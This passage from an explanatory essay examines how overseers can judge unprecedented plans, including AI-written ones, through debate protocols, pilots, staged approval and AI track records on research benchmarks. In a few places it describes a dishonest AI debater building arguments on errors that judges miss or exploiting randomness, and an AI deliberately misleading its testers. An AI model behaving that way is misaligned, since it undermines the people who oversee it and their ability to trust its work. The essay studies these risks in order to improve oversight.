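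The original main theorem contained an error caused by how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average over many questions. That is enough for training an AI system but less reassuring to a council judging a single plan.

### Checking a sample of the evidence

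*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems and whose guarantee holds for each individual question. An honest Alice with a suitable split wins against any strategy Bob uses, and Bob has a fixed method for choosing what to check that works whatever Alice does.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so at least one sixth of all the papers are on her list wrongly. A random check of the list therefore finds a false entry with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. The chance that 11 independent checks all miss is at most (3/4)¹¹, or about 4 percent, so Bob has at least a 95 percent chance of catching her, even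 if there are thousands of papers and he has no idea which entries are false.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single false entry would overturn the majority, and a random check would find it only one time in fifty. To rule it out, Bob has to check all 50. The same calculation for 99 papers gives these figures:

| Papers said to support the claim | False entries needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a false entry | Sensitivity ρ |
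|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, a measure from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Each part of the argument gets a weight, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. ρ is the smallest total weight that allows this. With 66 supporting papers, at least 17 must be reversed to overturn the majority, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks parts with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers weigh at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so each pick finds one with probability at least 1/ρ. The ρ in prover-estimator debate is the same quantity.

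The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance. If Bob shows that Alice's split exceeds it, she loses immediately, without anyone checking a paper. She loses even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim, because a false claim could come with an argument of the same form, and nobody could tell the two apart without checking everything. Li and colleagues add that an argument deserves suspicion if it depends on every piece of evidence and each piece depends on a fuzzy human judgement. Alice can still win if she finds a sturdier argument for the same claim.

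The number of debate runs needed rises quickly as claims are split into more levels. Whether a given paper is correct may be too hard for a person to judge, so Alice has to split that claim too. Bob must then pick a false part at every level, and with *d* levels his chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, and it takes about 190 runs to have a 95 percent chance of ending on a false claim at least once. At five levels it takes about 3,000. Checking everything would take far more work, since 99 parts at each of five levels make about 9.5 billion smallest claims.

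No set of rules can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but can't use how they arrive at their answers. Li and colleagues prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the smallest claims are all different, such a method needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions to keep its probability of error at or below ε. For three levels, with ρ at 4 and ε at 5 percent, that is 58 questions. The protocol's 190 is about three times as many, and the ratio stays the same at any depth. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the entire argument in advance.

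Beating it would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, and Li and colleagues doubt that methods requiring the equivalent of a person's source code could ever work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with no second debater, but one of its two versions similarly requires the result to hold even when a small share of answers are wrong. The other requires human judgement to follow a simple algebraic pattern.

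### Does a stable split exist?

A majority of papers is a convenient example because a claim about a majority can be true even if some papers don't fit it. Engineering plans often have less slack, since a defence fails if any essential part fails. When a conclusion needs all of its *n* parts to be true, its sensitivity is *n*. If a plan has one level of 200 essential parts, engineers can check them all. With three such levels, they would have to check eight million, and checking a random sample doesn't help.

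Spare structures make a plan easier to check as well as safer. Suppose the flood defence has 30 structures and any 20 of them are enough. If Alice says that all 30 will work, at least 11 must be faulty for the defence to fail, so the sensitivity is 30/11, or about 2.7. If the city needed all 30, one fault would be enough and the sensitivity would be 30. A control program that every structure depends on adds only 1 to the sensitivity, so a plan can include a few essential claims without becoming much harder to check.

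Claims don't all have to go through the same procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it an optimistic hope that claims divide into those that depend precisely on every step, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a body of noisy evidence. Software could check the first kind completely, leaving debate for the second. In the flood defence, for example, a computer can check a proof about the control program, while debate could handle the evidence on how sand affects the joints, which comes from many imperfect tests.

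We don't yet know how often plans have stable splits. Scientific claims with a lot of evidence behind them are the most promising, but an unprecedented plan will probably have little evidence on the points that make it new. Even many supporting studies may be weaker evidence than they seem if they all rely on the same model or data.

### Can people judge the smallest claims?

Real judges make mistakes, although the theory treats their verdicts on the smallest claims as correct by definition. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Even trained judges are prone to anchoring and hindsight bias, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). In an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made people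 more accurate, but they still got more than 40% of answers wrong.

The sampling argument can fail completely if all the judges make the same mistake. Suppose the 17 bad papers in the example all contain the same statistical error, and the judges don't recognise it. Bob still picks a bad paper about a quarter of the time, but the judges now pass it every time, so his chance of exposing Alice falls to zero. An AI trained to win debates also has an incentive to find errors that judges miss and base its arguments on them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

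Small claims can still be hard to judge. Splitting a plan into smaller claims helps if it moves the dispute from something people misjudge to something they judge well, like the size of sand grains, but it achieves little if every line of argument ends in the same mistaken belief. A Victorian debate about light could have been split into hundreds of claims, many of which assumed the aether existed.

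### When the parts are new, or the way they combine

Some of the smallest claims may themselves have no precedent, which matters less for claims about logic than for claims about facts. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, in which someone who doesn't know the terms can still see that a conclusion follows from the statements before it. But nobody can tell by logic alone whether a new kind of joint will survive thirty years on the sea bed. Alice can try to split that claim further, into corrosion, wear and marine growth, until she reaches things that engineers have measured. If she can't, Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question can't be settled. For the council, that would mean withholding approval until it had better evidence.

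Judging a plan by its parts is harder when the novelty lies in how the parts interact. In the protocol from Li and colleagues, everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining the parts, and people must be able to see that correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the whole. That is easy for a majority of papers, but for the flood defence it may be what is in doubt. Each structure might divert water exactly as Alice says, while the 30 together reflect waves onto the next town. Barnes and Christiano let the debaters argue about the interaction directly, by adding the question of which answer is better given all the claims made so far, but the judge still has to be able to assess it.

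A simulation can help with part of this. If it is deterministic, Alice and Bob can keep halving the run until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step, as they did with the prime numbers. A run of a million steps takes about 20 halvings, if Bob can repeat the calculation and see which half is wrong. The check would show only that Alice ran the simulation correctly.

Storms are also random, and Irving and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could exploit randomness in their method. The debater could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible while the storm as a whole is extremely unlikely. The council might then see the defence survive a storm that would almost never happen.

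Splitting the interaction into smaller interactions may not work either. Engineers could study all 435 pairs of structures and still miss a wave pattern that appears only when all 30 are in place. If they have no theory they trust for that pattern, they can't settle the question by further argument and will have to put some structures in the water.

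## Let trials decide: pilots, lotteries and staged approval

Once engineers have put a few structures in the water, the council no longer has to rely on argument alone. It can see whether the joints stick after a winter of drifting sand. The next city to consider the idea will also have a past case to look at.

Many funders, investors and regulators have a general policy of using trials to decide which plans go ahead. Forecasts about unprecedented plans are likely to be poor, because people get better at forecasting by comparing their guesses with results, and these plans have no past results. So the overseer should ask whether someone can try the plan at a scale where failure would be tolerable, then use the result, rather than a forecast, to decide what happens next.

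*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes a grant application that the geneticist Mario Capecchi made in 1980 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. The reviewers liked two of its three projects but unanimously opposed the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. The NIH awarded the grant but strongly advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and the review of his renewal began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

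One famous success is weak evidence of how often such risky projects succeed. But the foresight rule would have excluded this one, because the experts understood the idea and expected it to fail. One ordinary grant was enough to fund the work that proved them wrong.

### What a pilot is worth

The value of information is how much an overseer can expect to gain by seeing some evidence before deciding. Suppose a plan loses $100 million if it is bad and brings a net gain of $300 million if it is good. The overseer should approve it only if the probability that it is good exceeds 100/400, or 25 percent. The overseer's best guess is 20 percent, so approval would lose $20 million on average (0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 100), and the overseer refuses.

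The overseer could first run a $5 million pilot that 90 percent of good plans pass, along with 20 percent of bad ones. The chance that the plan is good and passes is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that it is bad and passes is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After a pass, the plan is good with probability 0.18/0.34, or 53 percent, so the overseer goes ahead. After a failure, that probability is 3 percent, so the overseer stops. The average gain is 0.18 × 300 − 0.16 × 100 − 5 = $33 million. All of this gain comes from the option to stop. An overseer who ran the pilot and then approved the plan regardless would lose $25 million on average.

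The same sums for other starting guesses, in millions of dollars, look like this:

| Probability that the plan is good | Refuse | Approve at once | Run the pilot, approve only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −60 | 4 |
| 20% | 0 | −20 | 33 |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 91 |
| 60% | 0 | 140 | 149 |
| 80% | 0 | 220 | 207 |

The pilot is the best choice for any starting guess between about 9 and 68 percent, and the width of that range is the best argument for trials. Without a reference class, two council members who guess 15 and 60 percent have no way to settle their disagreement, but both should vote for the pilot.

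But a pilot is worthless if it can't change what happens next. Junior researchers in the US often hear that they should win a pilot grant, collect preliminary data and then apply for a large grant. Shafer and Aswani (2026), in *The False Hope of Pilot Grants in a Politicized Era*, argue that federal funding freezes and fears of political interference in reviews have made the large grant much less certain, which makes the pilot less valuable. In the example above, if a successful pilot led to funding for the full plan only one time in ten, running the pilot would lose $1.2 million on average.

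### Paying in stages

Some funders design their programmes so that they can stop funding projects early. The Laude Institute, which receives $17.25 million from the US National Science Foundation for its Moonshots programme, gives eight teams $250,000 each. After six months, the teams compete for a multi-year award of $10 million. The institute therefore spends $2 million to learn where the $10 million should go. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares the scheme to a startup accelerator and complains that its topics favour research that industry wants.

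Staged funding can also favour projects that are easy to test early. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied venture capitalists who had begun giving a little money to many young companies and abandoning more of them after early tests. This led to a disproportionate rise in innovations whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply, while the share of complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less, fell. A flood defence is one such complex technology. Six months and $250,000 might produce a better simulation of it, but probably no structures in the sea.

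Large programmes can also be funded in stages. The National Science Foundation's X-Labs programme offers up to $1.5 billion in funding structured around milestones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. But someone has to choose the milestones in advance, and choosing them well requires some of the foresight that trials were supposed to replace.

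Other questions aren't ready even for a pilot. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset or agreed measure of success, and no news organisation has agreed to take part. A rival who proposes to study a popular English-language system has all three. A panel can reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, but if panels always favour the more feasible project, the small language will stay poorly studied because nobody studied it before. In November 2026 Trattner and LaRosa proposed limited preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. By that standard, a grant would be useful even if it showed that nobody could build the dataset.

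British policy is partly moving the other way. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, announced eight changes to grant assessment in September 2026. One of them concentrates money for government priorities on larger and longer awards, which means fewer applications to review. Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that this also raises the stakes of each application. Making fewer, larger awards gives a funder fewer chances to learn from small ones.

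### Funding without a forecast

Funders can also keep their usual grant size and rely less on reviewers' predictions. In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners from those. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) reports that funders in New Zealand, Switzerland and Germany have adopted lotteries. It also reports that the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache and his colleagues are trying to introduce one in a small Canadian programme for sleep research. Peyrache sits on a national review panel, and at a recent session he noticed that it was discussing some excellent, still unfunded applications for the fourth or fifth time. He argues that luck has always played a part above a certain level of quality, and that a lottery makes this explicit and saves time.

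A lottery can also produce better evidence about funding. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so later differences between them show what the grant achieved. But reviewers still have to decide which plans qualify for the draw, and they could exclude an unprecedented plan by marking it down for novelty.

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal over everyone else's objections. It is meant to stop a single hostile review from blocking an unusual project. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) cites an earlier study by Jerrim and de Vries in which one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55 percent to around 25 percent, even when the other reviewers had rated it highly.

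Carson and colleagues studied a less drastic reform, giving extra credit to proposals that divide reviewers. The NIH ranks applications mainly by their average score, so a project that everyone finds fairly good can beat one that some find brilliant and others poor. To learn whether scientists would make the same choice, the researchers listed 6,678 people who had received NIH grants between 2012 and 2016. Of those they could reach, about 9 percent, or 563 people, completed one of two experiments.

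In the main experiment, 313 scientists ranked four projects by funding priority in each of four rounds. The titles and abstracts came from real NIH grants, but the scores were invented. Each project had thirty scores, shown with their average and a measure of their spread. The researchers assigned the scores to projects at random, which let them separate the effect of disagreement from the appeal of the research.

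A project's average score mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation in the average raised the project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. An increase of one standard deviation in the variance, which measures how widely the scores differ, added 1.8 percentage points. The scientists would accept an average 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, if the variance were 1 higher.

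The weight the scientists gave to variance is enough to reverse some rankings. On a scale where 9 is the best score, one project in the experiment had an average of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5, while another had an average of 6.5 and a variance of 2.3. The second ranks higher under the NIH method. Adding a tenth of the variance to each average, as the scientists' preferences imply, gives 7.25 for the first and 6.73 for the second, so the project that divided the panel ranks higher. The scientists gave no further credit to projects whose reviewers had split into two opposed camps.

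Scientists favored projects with divided scores most when the project was close to their own research. For a scientist with an average degree of overlap, the variance of a project's scores counted about a tenth as much as the average score. It counted 16 percent as much when the overlap was one standard deviation higher, and for almost nothing when it was one standard deviation lower. The experiment also gave little support to the reasoning behind golden tickets, because a very low score hurt a project about as much as a very high one helped it.

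The second experiment tested the effect of changing the budget. Another 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. The project they dropped tended to have more divided scores than the ones they kept. When the researchers increased the budget instead, the scientists didn't use the extra money for projects with divided scores. So a funder that wants riskier research probably can't get it just by spending more.

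Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to four sets of project scores. This changed about 5 percent of funding decisions, or 10 percent when they used the preferences of the scientists closest to the subject. Nobody knows whether the changes would be improvements, because the experiment measured what scientists want to fund, and the NIH has not given researchers the individual scores needed to check whether divisive projects turn out better.

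A different approach, funding people instead of plans, has more evidence on its results. A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project, and a researcher whose project fails may not get the grant renewed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, appoints researchers for five years, typically renews them at least once and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of money to wind down or find other funding.

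Azoulay and colleagues compared the Howard Hughes researchers with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The Howard Hughes researchers published 39 percent more papers and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than any of their earlier papers. We would expect both more hits and more flops from people who take bigger risks.

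But the institute chose its researchers, and no statistical adjustment can fully correct for its skill at spotting talent. The researchers may also have had more money and prestige. According to the blog Nintil, the effect is probably too large to be true, and the model probably wouldn't work beyond a small elite. Even if it did, it requires a person to trust, and a council holding an AI-written plan may not have one.

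### When a regulator has no precedent

Comparing a new product with an earlier one can miss serious problems. Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market after the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Often the maker doesn't need a clinical trial. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant entered the market through a chain of such comparisons, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

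A device without a predicate falls automatically into the highest risk class, which normally requires the FDA's most demanding review. Since 1997 the De Novo route has offered an alternative for new devices of low or moderate risk. The maker submits evidence about the device itself, often including a clinical trial. The FDA decides whether its general rules, and any special requirements it writes for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the FDA creates a new category, and later devices can use the first one as their predicate.

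The FDA used this route in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor's interpretation. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without. IDx-DR then served as a precedent for similar products, and two years later the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, by comparing it with IDx-DR.

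The US Federal Aviation Administration writes special conditions when an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that existing rules don't adequately cover. These extra requirements are supposed to make the design as safe as those rules make ordinary aircraft. In 2007 the agency wrote them for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, one battery caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston and another failed during a flight in Japan, forcing an emergency landing. Regulators grounded the 787 until Boeing had changed the battery design.

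Nobody died, but the estimate had been badly wrong despite the testing. Regulators limited the damage because they could ground every 787 within days. An approval is reversible in this sense when the overseer can notice a problem and withdraw it before the harm becomes too great to bear.

### Acne treatment in Utah

Utah offers a recent example of staged approval. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't visited a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the plan's three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For roughly the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, each day. After that,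 doctors check a weekly sample.

The company has also limited the risks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. A patient who reacts badly can stop using the treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and any outcomes it has observed.

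The first stage shouldn't end at 100 patients unless the results are good. Utah made this kind of condition explicit for an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) rejected the request because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that the company must demonstrate consistent safety in one phase before the next can start, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

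If the first 100 patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 600 patients without serious harm, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.5 percent. At that rate, 500 people would be seriously harmed if the app spread to 100,000. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects doctors know well from decades of use, but it would not be for a new drug with unknown effects.

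This familiarity makes Utah an easy case, since only the decision-maker is new. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases, which is useful evidence because clinicians are good at treating acne. When an AI system proposes a treatment that no doctor has tried, doctors' agreement shows only that the idea looks good to them. Utah can also waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

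### Harms that a small trial misses

Some harms take longer to appear than any trial lasts. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, many of them by then in their teens. A trial that followed each pregnancy to the birth would have missed the cancer. Trials can also miss rare events. If the storm that threatens the city comes once a century on average, there is about a 90 percent chance that it won't occur during a ten-year pilot of the flood defence.

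Other harms appear only at full scale. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed under the crowds. Engineers then had growing numbers of people walk across one span. The sway stayed small until about 160 people were walking, then grew quickly as the bridge's movement led more of them to walk in time with it, which made the movement worse. A trial with 100 people would have missed the problem. Similarly, a pilot with three flood structures in an estuary could miss a danger that comes from waves reflected by thirty of them together.

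A trial may also differ from real use in ways that matter. Nolla's first patients are adults with mild or moderate acne who chose to sign up for an AI service, and doctors are available to them around the clock. If the company later treats teenagers, as its chief medical adviser hopes, the results may not carry over. The $5 million pilot example assumed that 20 percent of bad plans would pass. Engineers can learn such a figure from earlier pilots if the plan is of a familiar kind, but for an unprecedented plan they have to judge how closely the trial resembles real use, which still requires some of the forecasting that the trial was supposed to replace.

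Sometimes even the trial is irreversible. An organism engineered to spread through a wild population may not stay inside the test area, so a small release can become a full one. Some AI alignment work is also impossible to test safely. In such cases the overseer has to decide before the first trial, still without a precedent.

### Why a funder can tolerate failure and a city may not

A research funder can afford many failures because each one usually costs it no more than the grant. Lotteries, golden tickets and rewards for disagreement rely on this, since they let through more strange projects, both good and bad.

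These methods become dangerous when a bad project can do unlimited harm. Suppose ten reviewers each have a golden ticket that lets them approve a plan alone, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly backing a disastrous one. The chance that at least one of them approves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Disagreement is also harder to treat as a good sign. A panel split between "brilliant" and "hopeless" suggests a large possible gain when the plan is a cheap experiment, but when it is a flood defence, the sceptics may have found a flaw that would let the city flood.

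Pilots also lose much of their power. If a bad plan in the $5 million pilot example instead loses a hundred times what a good one gains, the overseer needs 99 percent confidence to approve it, and a pass raises confidence only from 20 to 53 percent. A single pilot can then no longer change the decision, so it is worth nothing by itself. Four passes in a row would be just enough, provided each was independent evidence.

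Repeated pilots can all miss the same flaw. Suppose that 20 percent of plans are good, and that a tenth of the bad ones have a flaw that appears only at full scale. These flawed plans make up 8 percent of all plans and pass every pilot, so no number of successful pilots can raise the probability that a plan is good above 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08), or 71 percent. That is far more than the funder with a 25 percent threshold needed, but well short of 99 percent.

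More pilots won't close that gap, but the council can reduce what it stands to lose. It could build the sea wall anyway and put the structures in front of it. If the structures fail in a great storm, the wall still protects the harbour, and the city loses only what it spent on them. This is expensive because the city pays for two defences and gives up the savings that made the AI's plan attractive. It also works only if the structures can't make matters worse. If they might focus a surge onto one section of the wall, or onto the next town, the wall no longer limits the loss, and the council needs some other reason for confidence before it allows all thirty to be built.

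## Rely on AI judgement that has proved itself on checkable tasks

The council could look for that confidence in the AI that designed the flood defence rather than in the design. Suppose the AI had already designed 300 bridges, harbours and drainage works (an invented figure), engineers had built or tested every one, and all of them had worked. The council could then consider that record when judging the flood defence, even though the design itself has no precedent.

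People often rely on track records. Few patients can judge a surgeon's plan, so they ask how the surgeon's earlier patients did. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, because it examines whatever produced the work. For a string theory textbook, that means looking into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. A reader could also check the textbook's claims directly, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation.

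Most judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, an engineering plan's persuasiveness is weaker evidence that the plan is good if its author could have made a bad plan look just as good.

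### From checked tasks to unchecked ones

The overseer infers that a system which does well on tasks people can check will also do well on tasks they can't. With no similar plans to compare, the overseer uses the system's earlier work as the reference class. People already trust AlphaGo's Move 37 on this basis.

An AI system's record can also be far more informative than a person's. An engineer may complete a few dozen large designs in a career, while testers can give identical copies of an AI thousands of problems, including some whose answers they already know. Testers can also study whether success on tasks people can check predicts success on tasks they can't. Carlsmith suggests sorting physics problems into three levels of difficulty, where people can check only the first two. If an AI trained on level 1 also does well on level 2, that is some evidence that an AI trained on both checkable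 levels would do well on level 3. Carlsmith thinks such studies of behaviour can be extremely powerful, as long as the AI isn't deliberately misleading its testers.

The alternative is often human judgement, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak test of work that people can't check by experiment or by formal methods such as proof. An AI system that has outperformed experts on every checkable task may well deserve more trust than they do on work of this kind.

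With 300 successes and no failures, the council could be fairly sure that the designer's failure rate is below 1 percent, because at that rate such a run has only about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰). That would roughly meet its 99 percent threshold if the flood defence were like the earlier designs. But suppose the council sees a 10 percent chance that the flood defence is so different that the record is no guide, and in that case would give the design a 50 percent chance of working. The council's confidence then can't exceed 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 percent, however long the record grows. To reach 99 percent, it would have to reduce that 10 percent doubt to 2 percent. More successes of the same kind wouldn't do that, but evidence about how well the AI's skill carries over to unfamiliar work might.

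### Choosing experiments when the results are measurable

Some of the best evidence comes from AI research, where AI systems can propose experiments and see the results within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments and learn from them. Its eight new tasks include some on selecting training data for language models. The system under test describes an experiment, a separate AI coder carries it out, and the system reads the results and decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

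The score measures how efficiently a system uses its computing time. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result that the system reached in 20, the system scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

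The argument needs this kind of record, but the results also show how hard it is to extrapolate from one. A model's scores on two tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more. If the advantage varies that much among eight tasks in one field, an overseer can't safely assume it will hold for a task in a different field.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's normal tests, systems could check their progress at any time, which real research seldom allows. On four tasks, the researchers also tried withholding the scores and not revealing how they would calculate them. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts never faced the harder version, so they might have done worse too. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden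 test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model sort 540 of the systems' submissions by novelty, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a component that doesn't exist in the literature. It found no inventions in these or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this isn't a particular weakness of AI. But it means the 2.3 figure measures skill at adapting and combining known methods, and an unprecedented plan may need a different skill.

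A reviewer also has to predict results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments. A naive forecaster would repeat the previous score, and even a perfect one would be slightly off because the same experiment gives different results when repeated. The best models have closed about half the gap between naive and perfect forecasts. The overseer in MONA needs forecasts of this kind, but would seldom have such a helpful series of earlier scores.

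### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gives the AI a problem to solve, while *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) let AI systems choose their own. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working once alone and once as a team of copies. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five. A separate AI then attempted all 415 proposals, which could reveal good ideas that the models had ranked low.

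The forecasts were useful. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.192, where zero is perfect. A forecaster who knew only how often such experiments passed would have scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well, so the proposer's extra reading and searching gave it no measurable advantage.

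The rankings were less useful. Three AI auditors judged the results, and the proposer's top-ranked experiment was their favourite in 38 percent of cases, against 20 percent for a random pick. However, the experiment that the proposer had written down first did about as well. Kanke estimates that the top-ranked experiment had an advantage of three percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15.

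Kanke also had AI judges rank the proposals before anyone ran them. The judges favoured obvious next steps. Their first choices were less likely than random picks to go beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. A funder looking for unusual research should be wary of such rankings, though Kanke didn't control for quality, so we can't say the judges penalised novelty itself.

No human scored any of these experiments, so the auditors' reliability matters. To test it, Kanke had another model insert one known defect into a copy of each of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. That is encouraging, but ten is a small sample, and two of the three auditors were also among the models that proposed the experiments.

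### When there are only opinions to compare with

Some research proposals would take years to test, and others might never have a clear result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from the AI company Anthropic, tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences had to serve as the standard.

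At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared that preference 53 percent of the time, about what chance would give. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Researchers from outside the discussion agreed 68 percent of the time with the revised judgements that the discussants were strongly confident in. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

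For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the preferences 60 percent of the time. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

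Claude Opus 5 was one of those near chance, although it had roughly matched the experts on four TasteVal tasks when it could see its scores. This is a reason not to infer good judgement in general from success on measurable tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because with only 92 pairs each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and TASTE compares opinions rather than measuring results as TasteVal does.

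Some of the models' errors are also easy to identify, and perhaps to fix. Changing the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs.

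How often a model agrees with experts is an uncertain guide to how often it is right. Suppose experts pick the better proposal 70 percent of the time, and a model agrees with them 60 percent of the time. The model could be right as little as 30 percent of the time, if it never corrects one of their mistakes, or as much as 90 percent, if it avoids all of them. If its errors are independent of theirs, it is right 75 percent of the time, more often than the experts. Only results could show how often it is right. An inconsistency such as an order effect is clearer evidence of error, because a model that picks a different proposal when the two are swapped must be wrong one of those times.

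TASTE's filtering also leaves only the pairs that people find easiest to agree on. Such a filter might well discard an unprecedented plan.

### Recognising what is new

An overseer may want to know whether a plan is new before judging whether it is good. Many automated research systems check for this so that they don't spend computing time on something already published.

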